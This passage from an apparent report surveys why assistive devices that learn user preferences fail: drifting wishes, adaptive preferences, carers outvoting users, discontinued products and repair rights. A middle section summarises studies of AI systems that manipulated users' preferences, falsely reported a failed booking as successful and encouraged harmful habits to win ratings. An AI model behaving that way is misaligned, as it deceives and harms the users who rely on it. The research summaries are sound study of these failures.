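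Finally, people can change what they value. In 1999 Carolyn Schwartz and Meir Sendor reported on five people with multiple sclerosis whom they had trained to support others with the disease by telephone. The five later described a dramatic change in how they thought of themselves and related to other people. A device chosen for their old goals might have served the new ones badly, even if their symptoms had stayed the same.

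### Lag and noise

Averaging more readings makes a system less sensitive to an error in any one of them, but slower to follow a change in what the user wants. Suppose a user wants the robot to stop 1 centimetre farther away each month, and the robot gets one reading of that distance each month. If it averages the last 12 readings, which are 0 to 11 months old, their mean age is 5.5 months and its estimate is 5.5 centimetres too short. If it averages only the last three, their mean age is one month and its estimate is 1 centimetre too short.

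However, single readings are noisy, because users hesitate, make slips and have bad days. If each reading has a variance of σ², an average of n independent readings has a variance of σ²/n. The three-month average thus has four times the variance of the 12-month one. If the right distance drifts by d a month, the two errors combine as follows:

expected squared error = (d(n − 1)/2)² + σ²/n

The table gives the result for readings with a typical error (σ) of 3 centimetres.

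| Monthly drift | Average of 12 readings | Average of 3 readings | Latest reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 cm | 1.05 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 cm | 31.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The long average is best for a user who changes slowly and by far the worst for one who changes fast. The robot doesn't know how fast its user changes and must estimate this from the same noisy readings. More frequent readings would reduce both errors. Averaging twelve weekly readings gives the same low variance as averaging twelve monthly ones and lags by only five and a half weeks, but the user has to answer about four times as often.

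### Forgetting, detecting change and asking again

Averaging only recent answers is a simple form of forgetting. A smoother form keeps every answer but reduces its weight as it ages. If the robot halves each answer's weight every month, its estimate has the same lag and variance as the three-month average. Forgetting does not itself add questions, but the user must keep supplying answers to replace the old ones, even if nothing has changed.

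Change detection avoids this by keeping the old estimate until new answers contradict it. With readings like those above and a well-established estimate, if the robot raised an alarm whenever a reading was more than 6 centimetres off, it would raise a false alarm about once in 22 readings. Waiting for two such readings in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in 500 readings, but the robot would then take six readings on average to react to a lasting jump of 6 centimetres, instead of two. These figures assume that errors are independent, but bad days often come in runs, so a week of poor sleep could cause a false alarm even if the robot waited for two readings.

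Both methods tend to discard too much when only some preferences have changed. After a fall, a user may want the robot to approach more slowly but make as many announcements as before. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose selective forgetting for a system that chooses among language models' answers. The system keeps a running average of its errors in predicting each user's ratings. When a new error exceeds that average, the system increases its uncertainty only about the features of the option it just chose, so it explores more where its predictions have failed.

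The latest error makes up 70% of the running average. With ratings from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.1 followed by an error of 0.6 gives a new average of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the system reacts at once. If the next error is 0.1 again, the average drops to about 0.2.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used data from 1,500 people and 21 language models, and simulated change by flipping some users' preferences. On a 100-point scale, selective forgetting scored 4 points higher than always choosing the option with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than forgetting everything at the same rate. A model that had stopped learning before the change scored 48, below the 54 it would have scored by choosing at random. Devices that learn only during setup may therefore fail users whose needs change, although real preferences seldom flip so neatly.

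The method needs a rating after every interaction, which few users of a kitchen robot would want to provide. It also added uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so errors large enough to trigger forgetting were common. If a user's pain varies from day to day, the system could repeatedly become unsure about preferences the user had already made clear.

A system can also fail to notice a change because it no longer offers the options that would reveal it. *PREFER* (2026), a paper on personalised summaries of reviews, simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another. Two learning methods adapted with a delay, but the one that chose its material partly at random recovered better. A robot that has learned to approach slowly would likewise have to try a faster approach now and then, which would sometimes annoy or frighten the user.

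The most direct method is to ask the user again. Houben and colleagues' test of about 15 comparisons for noise reduction would take one to two hours a year if a wearer repeated it every month. Writing a monthly comment of average length would take more than seven hours a year for someone who types 2 words a minute. Asking only after an apparent change would reduce the work, but it would miss people who have stopped expecting the device to improve. Leaving the user to start every change takes even less work, but the settings could stay out of date indefinitely for someone who never opens the menu.

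### When the scale itself moves

Ratings can stay the same even when a person's life changes greatly. People who become seriously ill often rate their quality of life about as highly as before. One explanation is response shift, a change in what the person means by the rating. In their 1999 model, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz describe three forms. A person's internal standards may change, so that pain they once called severe now counts as moderate. Their priorities may change, for instance from work to family. Or they may redefine what they are rating, so that "getting about" comes to include travelling by wheelchair.

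Suppose a user rates a robot 6 out of 10 in January and again in June. A learning system would register no change. One way to check whether the user's standards have shifted is to ask them in June to rate the robot's January performance again by their present standards. If they now give it a 4, they judge that the robot has improved by 2 points. But they may misremember January, or assume that the robot must have improved after so much effort.

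Pairwise comparisons avoid part of the problem, because the user judges both options at the same moment and by the same standard. They don't help when priorities change, since an old comparison reflects what mattered to the user when they made it. They also don't show whether the user is better off than before. A person may prefer a robot to approach slowly rather than quickly in both January and June, even though they like the robot less by June.

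Response shift can reflect a real change in what a person values, so a system should not treat it only as an error to correct. If someone really has come to care more about talking to their grandchildren than about walking, their new rating is accurate for their life now, and the system should use it and give the old ratings less weight.

### Wanting less because less is on offer

Some changes of preference look more like resignation. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. He called preferences like the fox's adaptive preferences. They shrink to fit the available options without any deliberate choice, and Elster distinguishes this from a conscious effort to be content with what is possible.

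The Seattle parents had stopped hoping for a communication device, so a system that learned from what they said might record that they did not want one. Similarly, a wheelchair user without accessible transport may stop asking about evening events. A software agent may then stop suggesting them, and not resume when a new accessible bus service starts.

The idea is also easy to misuse. An outsider can dismiss a disabled person's contentment as mere adaptation, and then nothing the person says will count against that judgment. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning is circular, because it treats the contentment as suspect only by assuming that disability makes life worse. People rarely dismiss a non-disabled person's satisfaction in this way, though everyone's wishes adapt to what is available. In a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argues that many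 are rational and that the test should be the person's own appraisal of them.

Elster's account suggests a fairer test of a preference than an outsider's opinion. If a preference exists only because an option is missing, it should tend to reverse when the option becomes available, whereas a preference based on experience should last. Thaddeus could have had a prosthetic hand and turned it down for reasons he could explain, so his preference isn't sour grapes. The Seattle parents had never received the device, so finding out whether they wanted it meant delivering it. A learning system can apply the same test by mentioning the new bus service once and accepting the answer if the user still prefers to stay in.

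### A model of preferences that change

When a person's wishes change, a learning system has to decide whether to satisfy the earlier wishes or the later ones, and better tracking cannot settle that choice. The choice is harder if the system helped cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues, formulates the problem mathematically.

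The usual model of a learning agent has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The rule for what happens next becomes

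T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a leads both to the new situation s′ and to the new state of mind θ′. The agent's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges those actions.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to see them, so the first showing has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later showing +100. If each step is scored by Bob's judgement at the time, showing him the theories at every one of H steps gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), which is 0 for two steps, 100 for three and 800 for ten. If doing nothing scores 0, the best policy for any period longer than two steps is to convert Bob. If his original judgement counted throughout, the total would be −100H, and the best policy would be to leave him alone.

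The mathematics cannot show whether the original Bob is right. The numbers would be the same for a robot that coaxed a reluctant user into exercises that the user later valued, and many people would approve of that. Someone therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Eight ways to choose, and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

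| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | All earlier objections drop out, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old wishes and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them change for the better, and may still influence them badly |
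| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how their wishes develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | That of one state of mind chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
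| Unambiguous benefit | Every state of mind the person could reach | The system may act only if none of them would prefer inaction, which often rules out everything else |

Optimising initial reward is closest to how a device works if it learns the user's wishes during setup and then keeps that estimate. A robot that learned a user's wishes in the frightening first weeks after a spinal injury would keep applying them long after the fear had gone. Relying on the user's first wishes does not even prevent the system from influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant pushes him to become one, and he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

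Privileged reward resembles the misuse of adaptive preferences because it lets a designer or clinician overrule the user by appealing to what the user "really" wants. Unambiguous benefit is the most respectful of the eight, but a system that needed every possible future self's approval could do very little. For example, it might not be allowed to encourage exercise, because some version of the user would always rather be left alone.

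The model assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. It also assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for a robot that someone relies on to eat. Carroll and colleagues point out that the first assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. Their examples are deliberately simple and prove only that each objective can go wrong, not how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

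Most devices in this field are too simple to plan a change in their users. A trainable hearing aid does not work out that a wearer with different tastes would be easier to satisfy. As a side effect, its starting volume can still influence what the wearer settles for. The danger that Carroll and colleagues describe grows when a system can try many strategies and learn from approval, as software agents built on language models can.

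### Language models that learned to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such behaviour would emerge from training. They trained a small language model, which had already had safety training, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

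In one task the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about errors, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a task resembling therapy, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

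The remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model then steered people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short planning horizon did not prevent the problem.

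No real users took part, and the researchers had picked tasks where they expected trouble. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how common it would be. The booking task is the most relevant to assistive systems, because it depended only on the user being unable to check. A blind person who asks an app to read a medicine label often can't check either. If the app learned from ratings, a confident wrong answer might well score better than an honest "I can't read this".

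Milder cases have since appeared among real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. In a live test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, but its tone became more bubbly and its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. With too much weight on hearts, the model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers managed this by balancing hearts against separate helpfulness and safety scores.

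OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trial users seemed to like the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

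People's ratings reward flattery, and flattery can change what they want to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the flattering chatbot were 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher. A system that learned from those ratings would learn to flatter, and would change its users' intentions by doing so. The study measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

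Later work suggests that feedback is only one source of flattery, and perhaps not the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three open models. After the models had been trained to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results weaken the common claim that people's preferences cause chatbots to flatter. They do not contradict Williams and colleagues, whose model kept learning from the reactions of the users it was trained to please.

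Personalisation can add to the problem even when the model learns nothing new. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models messages containing claims that often called for correction or doubt. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message, the models wrongly agreed 7 percentage points more often on average. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so it is not inevitable. The profiles described invented people, and the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

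Many software agents store notes about their users in a similar form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. That would suit a question about whether a medicine is safe to stop, unless the profile also contains the list of the user's other medicines, which the agent would need to answer.

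## Who decides what the system learns

Even a system that tracks its user's wishes perfectly can act on them only within limits that other people set. Bruce Goguen knew what speeds he wanted from his wheelchair long before he and his wife got access to the maker's app. A robot's designers set many of these limits before any user meets it. Andriella and colleagues point out that designers decide how far the robot may act on its own initiative, what it may sense and infer, and which objectives it pursues. If the designers of a robot that helps people eat have fixed the pace of a meal, the robot will never learn to slow down, even if its user repeatedly asks it to.

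### What counts as success, and who can see it

Designers also choose how to measure whether a system works. Moxie, a companion robot from the American company Embodied, helped children practise social skills. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told Fortune (2022) that some children with social anxiety had made friends and stopped talking to the robot. He considered this a success, though bad for business. A robot that learned to maximise conversation would have treated the same outcome as a failure, and might have tried to keep the children talking. Similarly, a robot that helps people eat could aim for short meals, little spilled food or a contented user, and a care home and its residents might choose different aims.

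Moxie's app let parents follow their child's progress. Few people would object to that for a five-year-old, but an adult might well object to an app that reported every meal to relatives. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a US government request for advice, warns that software can detect a disability from data as ordinary as mouse movements. The software could then track the condition, perhaps before the person has a diagnosis, and a landlord or employer could use the result against them.

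Data collection is a particular privacy risk for people who use AAC, because they may have no way to say something private without the device. The same response notes that human operators who relay telephone calls for deaf people must keep what they hear confidential. It calls for communication devices to come with a plain explanation of what data they use, who uses it and why, and an easy way to pause data collection.

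### When the carer answers more often

Suppose a robot feeds a woman who wants two mouthfuls a minute. Answering questions tires her, so she gives the robot five answers a week. Her carer prefers four mouthfuls a minute and gives 20 answers. A system that pools the answers and takes their average settles on

(5 × 2 + 20 × 4) / 25 = 3.6

mouthfuls a minute. At her own pace a meal of 60 mouthfuls would take half an hour, but at this pace it takes less than 17 minutes. Further weeks of answers won't help, because her share of them stays at a fifth. The system only becomes more certain that 3.6 is right.

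Pairwise comparisons can make matters worse. If the robot asks whether two or four mouthfuls is better, 80% of the answers favour four. The Bradley-Terry rule then gives four a reward that is higher by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. Using the rule this way assumes that one person gave all the answers, so the woman's five answers count as slips by somebody who prefers four mouthfuls. A robot that picks the higher reward will feed her at exactly the carer's pace.

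One remedy is to give each person the same total weight, however often they answer. With one carer, the pace would then be three mouthfuls a minute. But in a care home where six members of staff all prefer four, equal weights give (2 + 6 × 4) / 7, or about 3.7, which is worse for the woman than simple pooling with one carer. The designer could instead give her answers extra weight, but to bring the pace down to 2.2 with one carer, each of her answers would have to count as much as 36 of the carer's. It would then be simpler to leave the carer's answers out.

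Keeping a separate model for each person avoids the averaging. The system would estimate two for the woman and four for the carer, and show them that they disagree. They could then look for a solution the robot would never find, such as the carer doing another job nearby during the meal. However, the system has to identify who is answering. A carer may tap the answers on the user's tablet, and recognising people by voice or face means collecting still more data about them.

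The woman could also have a veto. She might rule out anything above two and a half mouthfuls a minute, so the carer's answers would count only up to that limit. To use the veto with food in her mouth, she would need something as simple as a switch that stops the robot. Separate models with a veto seem the best of these remedies for a matter as personal as eating, because they protect her even in weeks when she is too tired to answer. The carer's answers could still decide matters that mainly affect the carer, such as where the robot stands between meals.

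### What carers and clinicians are protecting

The carer may have good reasons for wanting four mouthfuls a minute. If somebody has to stay in the room, the woman's preferred pace adds 15 minutes to every meal, or 45 minutes a day, and other residents may be waiting. At home, a routine that exhausts an unpaid relative could eventually leave the user without that relative's help. These reasons should be considered, but they concern the carer's time. A system that records 3.6 as the woman's own preference hides the staff shortage from the manager, who might be able to address it.

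Clinicians may have to overrule users to keep them safe. A person with swallowing difficulties who likes to eat quickly could choke, so a therapist might limit how fast a robot feeds them. Such limits can also help people learn. The Sun Journal describes Michael Straight, a former jockey paralysed from the chest down, who badly wanted an exoskeleton so he could walk. He had to pass tests of balance and strength before he could use it at home. He failed repeatedly over several months and became stronger and more skilled as a result. A system that gave him what he asked for would have sent him home too early.

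A limit of this kind is easier to defend than a carer's general preference, because it is tied to a specific danger and ends when the person passes the test. A clinician who sets one on a learning system should therefore record the reason for it and a date to review it. Otherwise, the robot may still be enforcing the limit years after the danger has gone.

### When the user cannot easily answer

Some people cannot give even five answers a week, and a proxy may then have to speak for them. Relatives and carers know a great deal about the person but can still misjudge what the person wants. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if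 the patient had chosen them or had discussed the subject with them beforehand. A carer who watches someone eat every day may well be a better judge of pace than of life support, but could still be wrong.

The same carer could also give different answers to "What would she choose?", "What is best for her?" and "What would suit you?" If the system stores only the number four, nobody can later tell which question it answers, so the system should also record the question and who answered it. It should keep the woman's own signals, such as turning her head away, closing her mouth or leaving food on the plate, separate from other people's opinions. These signals still need interpreting, since she might turn away because the robot is too fast or because she is full.

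### Supported decision-making

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, offers an alternative to deciding in someone's place. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, meaning they can hold rights and make legally recognised decisions. Governments must give them access to the support they need to do so.

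In supported decision-making, someone the user trusts might explain the options, allow more time or interpret gestures, but the user makes the decision. A proxy decides for the user, traditionally according to what the proxy thinks is in the user's best interests. For the woman with the eating robot, a supporter could arrange one lunch at each pace, show her a picture of each afterwards and watch where she looks. Even if the supporter thought she had chosen badly, they would still have to set the robot to the pace she chose.

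Article 12 also requires that support respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. Measures that affect a person's legal capacity should last for the shortest time possible and be open to regular, independent review. A carer whose shift is easier at four mouthfuls a minute has a conflict of interest, so someone else should run the trial lunches if possible.

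Sometimes nobody can establish what a person wants, even after a serious effort. The UN committee that monitors the convention says in its General Comment No. 1 (2014) that decisions should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. Someone interpreting the woman's wishes would have to point to evidence about her, for instance that she always ate slowly and liked to talk between mouthfuls. A proxy acting in her best interests could point to a nutrition target. Another person is deciding for her either way, but others who know her can check an interpretation against her history.

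Countries disagree about how far Article 12 goes. The committee wants governments to replace substitute decision-making, in which a proxy decides for someone, with support. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared its understanding that substitute decisions are still allowed as a last resort, with safeguards. The article concerns legal capacity and does not directly regulate device settings such as the speed of a spoon, but designers could still distinguish between supporting a user's decision and making it for her. A system could ask a helper how the user showed her choice, and record that separately from the helper's own opinion.

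### Algorithms that assessors cannot overrule

Payers can shape a person's daily life more than designers do, because they determine how much human help the person gets. In Australia, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined home-care funding under a new programme since November 2025. An assessor completes a survey about the older person, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels and a priority. The Australian National Audit Office describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it does not learn. But like a learning system, it turns information about one person into a decision, and the assessor who has met that person cannot change the decision.

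Assessors had expected to be able to adjust the tool's results, as official guidance from May 2025 allowed (HelloCare, 2025). But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence given to a Senate inquiry, the decision to remove this power dated from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the decision came about a year before the guidance.

In July 2026 the government partly gave way. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that assessment organisations would be able to refer complex cases to the "system governor", the official responsible for the scheme. The Senate went further and voted for a bill that would let assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. An industry body, Ageing Australia, said it had over 150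 examples of wrong results.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found in October 2026 that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors still had no legal power to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not see how assessment answers produced it. The department had published information about the funding algorithm that month, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so it is unknown how often they were wrong. In November, a Senate committee also called for a change in the law, as Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*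 (2026) reports.

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because if every assessor could change the result, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor or a more forceful family. The department also used more than 200,000 completed assessments to improve the funding algorithm. But applying a rule consistently also repeats its mistakes. The government could let assessors override a result if they give a written reason, and then audit how often each assessor does so. This would keep most of the consistency, and the reasons would show where the rules go wrong. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027.

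In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the weekly hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 to 32 as a result. A cut like that would affect what an eating robot learns, because a carer with less time has more reason to prefer four mouthfuls a minute.

Outside pressure can improve a payer's behaviour. In an earlier investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2026) examined how Australia's disability insurance agency handled requests for assistive technology and made 14 recommendations. The agency accepted 12 and has carried out all 12. The Ombudsman credits the agency with making applications easier and communicating more clearly, but this does not yet show that more people get the devices they need. The agency's scheme is also moving towards computer-guided budgets, according to Healthed's *First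 Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, so its participants may soon face the same question of who can overrule the computer.

### When the maker stops

A company can also end a service that its users want to keep. Microsoft's Soundscape app used three-dimensional sound to tell blind people what was around them. Microsoft withdrew the app after more than six years, and existing copies worked only until the end of August 2023. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Soundscape* explains that it is natural to end some projects as a research portfolio changes. *Microsoft Soundscape Update Discontinued*, from NCBI, an Irish organisation for blind people, objects that the decision ignored the effect on blind people's future mobility.

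Microsoft did publish the code, which softened the loss. VoiceVista's *What does Microsoft soundscape do?* describes an app that other developers offer as a continuation of the service. Publishing code costs little for a company leaving a field, but it works as a remedy only if someone else has the skill and money to run the software.

Barak Ventura and colleagues write that Toyota invested nearly $300 million in BLAID, a wearable navigation device for blind people, and cancelled it before release, though they give no source for the figure. They complain that when large companies change direction, they squeeze out smaller makers whose products might have served blind people better.

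The consequences are worse when the device is inside someone's body. The Argus II, from the American company Second Sight, used a camera in a pair of glasses and an implant in the eye to give users a simple picture made of 60 points of light. More than 350 people received one. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that the company wrote to users in July 2019 that it would stop making the implant but keep supporting it for years to come. In March 2020 the company ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling users.

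One user, Ross Doerr, heard about the layoffs only when he rang his vision therapist, who had just lost her job. He later struggled to find out whether he could safely have a dental X-ray, and could not get an answer about an MRI scan when his doctor suspected a brain tumour. Some users could still get spare glasses from a limited stock, but nobody could repair the implants. Implants could also fail while Second Sight was still in business. Barbara Campbell's stopped working in the New York subway in 2013 and never worked again.

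Companion robots can stop all at once, because many depend on the maker's servers. *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (Axios, December 2024) reported that Embodied was closing and expected all its Moxie robots to stop working, probably within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that its terms allowed it to end the service without notice and that it could not offer refunds. The company promised to delete children's data when it dissolved, but if another company bought the business, the data would pass to the buyer, who would decide how to use it. Engineers later released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot from their own computer.

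When a personalised system is discontinued, the user also loses the work they put into teaching it. Andriella and colleagues want designers to plan for the system's retirement from the start, including what happens to data and learned models, and how to support people who have become attached to a robot. Designers should also let users take their preferences with them. A written note that someone wants two mouthfuls a minute would be useful to the next robot, even one made by a different company.

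### The right to repair

Straight's exoskeleton stopped working in June 2024, after nearly a decade of use, because the watch that controlled it had failed. The maker, Lifeward, told him it no longer repaired devices more than five years old. He offered to fix it himself but could not find one of the parts. After three months of calls, he went to a local television station, and the company soon sent him a new watch overnight. Its chief executive apologised and explained that the US regulator had approved the exoskeleton for only five years of use, but that this repair did not materially affect its structure.

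Concern for safety is reasonable when a machine holds up a paralysed person, but it does not explain why Straight had to wait until a reporter called. A survey that summer would have counted him as someone who had stopped using his device, and no improvement in fit or learning would have changed that.

Repair laws are spreading slowly. Colorado's law, which helped Goguen, covers powered wheelchairs. Washington State's 2025 law, which took effect in January 2026, covers wheelchairs and other mobility equipment. A European directive that applies from July 2026 covers phones and tablets, on which many communication apps run. Access to parts, manuals and software tools would have solved Straight's problem in days. It would have helped Moxie's owners less, because their robots were intact but had lost their server. A right to repair a learning system would need to include the software that runs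 it and the preferences it has stored.

### Reasons to keep quiet

All these arrangements affect the feedback, because someone who depends on a carer, a payer or a maker may have good reason not to complain. Suppose the woman with the eating robot values the slow pace at 1 more than the fast one, but expects that asking for it will annoy her carer, which she counts as a loss of 2. The fast pace is then ahead by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry rule she chooses the slow pace only 27% of the time, compared with 73% without the worry. Her choices are sensible, but the robot learns the opposite of how she likes to eat. It will keep feeding her quickly even after a more patient carer takes over.

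Insurers give people another reason not to say that they have stopped using a device. Barak Ventura and colleagues note that insurers often see abandoned devices as wasted money and may refuse to fund others. A person who admits to abandoning one may therefore be risking funding for the next.

There is good evidence that people who depend on care keep complaints to themselves. In 2019 the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, published a survey of people who had used health or social care. Of those who had kept a concern to themselves, about a third did not want to seem like troublemakers, and 37% thought that nothing would change. *They Make You Pay*, a 2023 report by Eilon Caspi, uses inspection reports on American nursing homes to collect accounts of residents' fear of retaliation. These accounts show that the fear can be well founded, but they don't show how common it is,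 because Caspi was looking for cases of it.

None of this evidence measures how much fear distorts the answers people give to a learning device. Researchers could find out by asking users the same questions twice, once with the carer in the room and once in private, in random order. The private answers would be useful only if the carer could not read them later in the robot's log.

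## Whether user involvement and control keep devices in use

Defenders of all three explanations recommend involving users, but for different reasons. If devices fail because they fit badly, users know things the clinician needs to hear. If they fail because they have learned too little, users can supply the missing data. If they fail because power is unequal, involvement helps only when users can change the outcome. "Involvement" can also mean helping to choose a device, helping to design it, or controlling it from day to day, so a person who chose their own wheelchair may still have no access to its settings.

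### Choosing a device

Patients at a rehabilitation centre in northern Italy abandoned far fewer assistive devices after the centre changed how it prescribed them. Verza, Carvalho and colleagues (2006), in *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluating the need for assistive technology*, studied the devices that 54 people with multiple sclerosis obtained there between 1997 and 2002. Until the end of 1999, a rehabilitation physician prescribed devices on a physiotherapist's recommendation. From 2000, an occupational therapist and a psychologist joined them, and the team assessed patients by a standard protocol. Patients abandoned 25 of the 67 devices from the first period (37.3%) but only 8 of the 84 from the second (9.5%).

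The fall is too large to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused it. People who got a device in 1997 may have had five more years to abandon it than people who got one in 2002. Most abandonment in both periods happened immediately or within a year, so the extra time probably explains only part of the difference. Devices may also have improved, and staff may have followed patients more closely once they had a new protocol to test. Patients had nearly three devices each, so one person abandoning three at once would have changed the first period's rate by more than four percentage points.

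It is also unclear how much more say the patients had. The team added two professions and a protocol, and either change could have helped without giving patients more influence. Sime, Bissoli and colleagues (2021), in *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment*, report that non-acceptance accounted for 30.3% of the abandonment in the Italian study, which would be 10 of the 33 devices. A psychologist might well have prevented some of those cases.

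A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the new procedure. *Effects of a caregiver-inclusive assistive technology intervention*, by Mortenson, Demers and colleagues, reports a Canadian trial with 90 pairs, each an older person with limited mobility and a family carer. In one group, an occupational therapist followed a 20-step protocol and negotiated a plan with both people. The plan could include devices, repairs, funding, training and further visits. The other group received the usual service.

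The negotiated plans dealt with significantly more of the problems that the pairs had named. Over 58 weeks, however, the groups did not differ in how independent the older people were or how burdened their carers felt. Therapists giving the usual service had also involved carers, so the trial compared formal involvement with informal involvement and could not show what happens when nobody consults the family. It also did not measure abandonment, so the Italian result still lacks a proper test.

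### Being asked and getting what one asked for

Involving users can also raise hopes that go unmet. *User involvement in service delivery predicts outcomes of assistive technology use* (Borg, Larsson and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 136 hearing-aid users and 149 wheelchair users in Bangladesh. The study counted users as consulted if anyone at the facility had asked what type of device they wanted, where they would use it or what for. By that low standard, 71% of the hearing-aid users and 60% of the wheelchair users had been consulted.

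Hearing-aid users who were consulted had about three times the odds of reporting little remaining difficulty as those who were not, and consulted wheelchair users had about two and a half times the odds, after adjusting for training, measurement and where people lived. But consulted people did not use their devices for longer each day. Consulted wheelchair users also had only about a third the odds of being satisfied. Borg and colleagues suggest that consultation may have created expectations that the available wheelchairs could not meet.

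That explanation is plausible and fits the view that unequal power is to blame, but the result is fragile. Before the adjustments, wheelchair users who had been consulted were slightly more satisfied than the others, though the difference could have been chance. Training had a much stronger link with satisfaction, with trained users having nearly eight times the odds of being satisfied. The survey also covered only people who still used their devices, so it can't show whether consulting users prevents abandonment. Borg and colleagues cite an American study in which people left out of the decision abandoned somewhat more devices. This agrees with Phillips and Zhao's finding about ignored opinions, but neither study assigned people to have their opinions heard or ignored.

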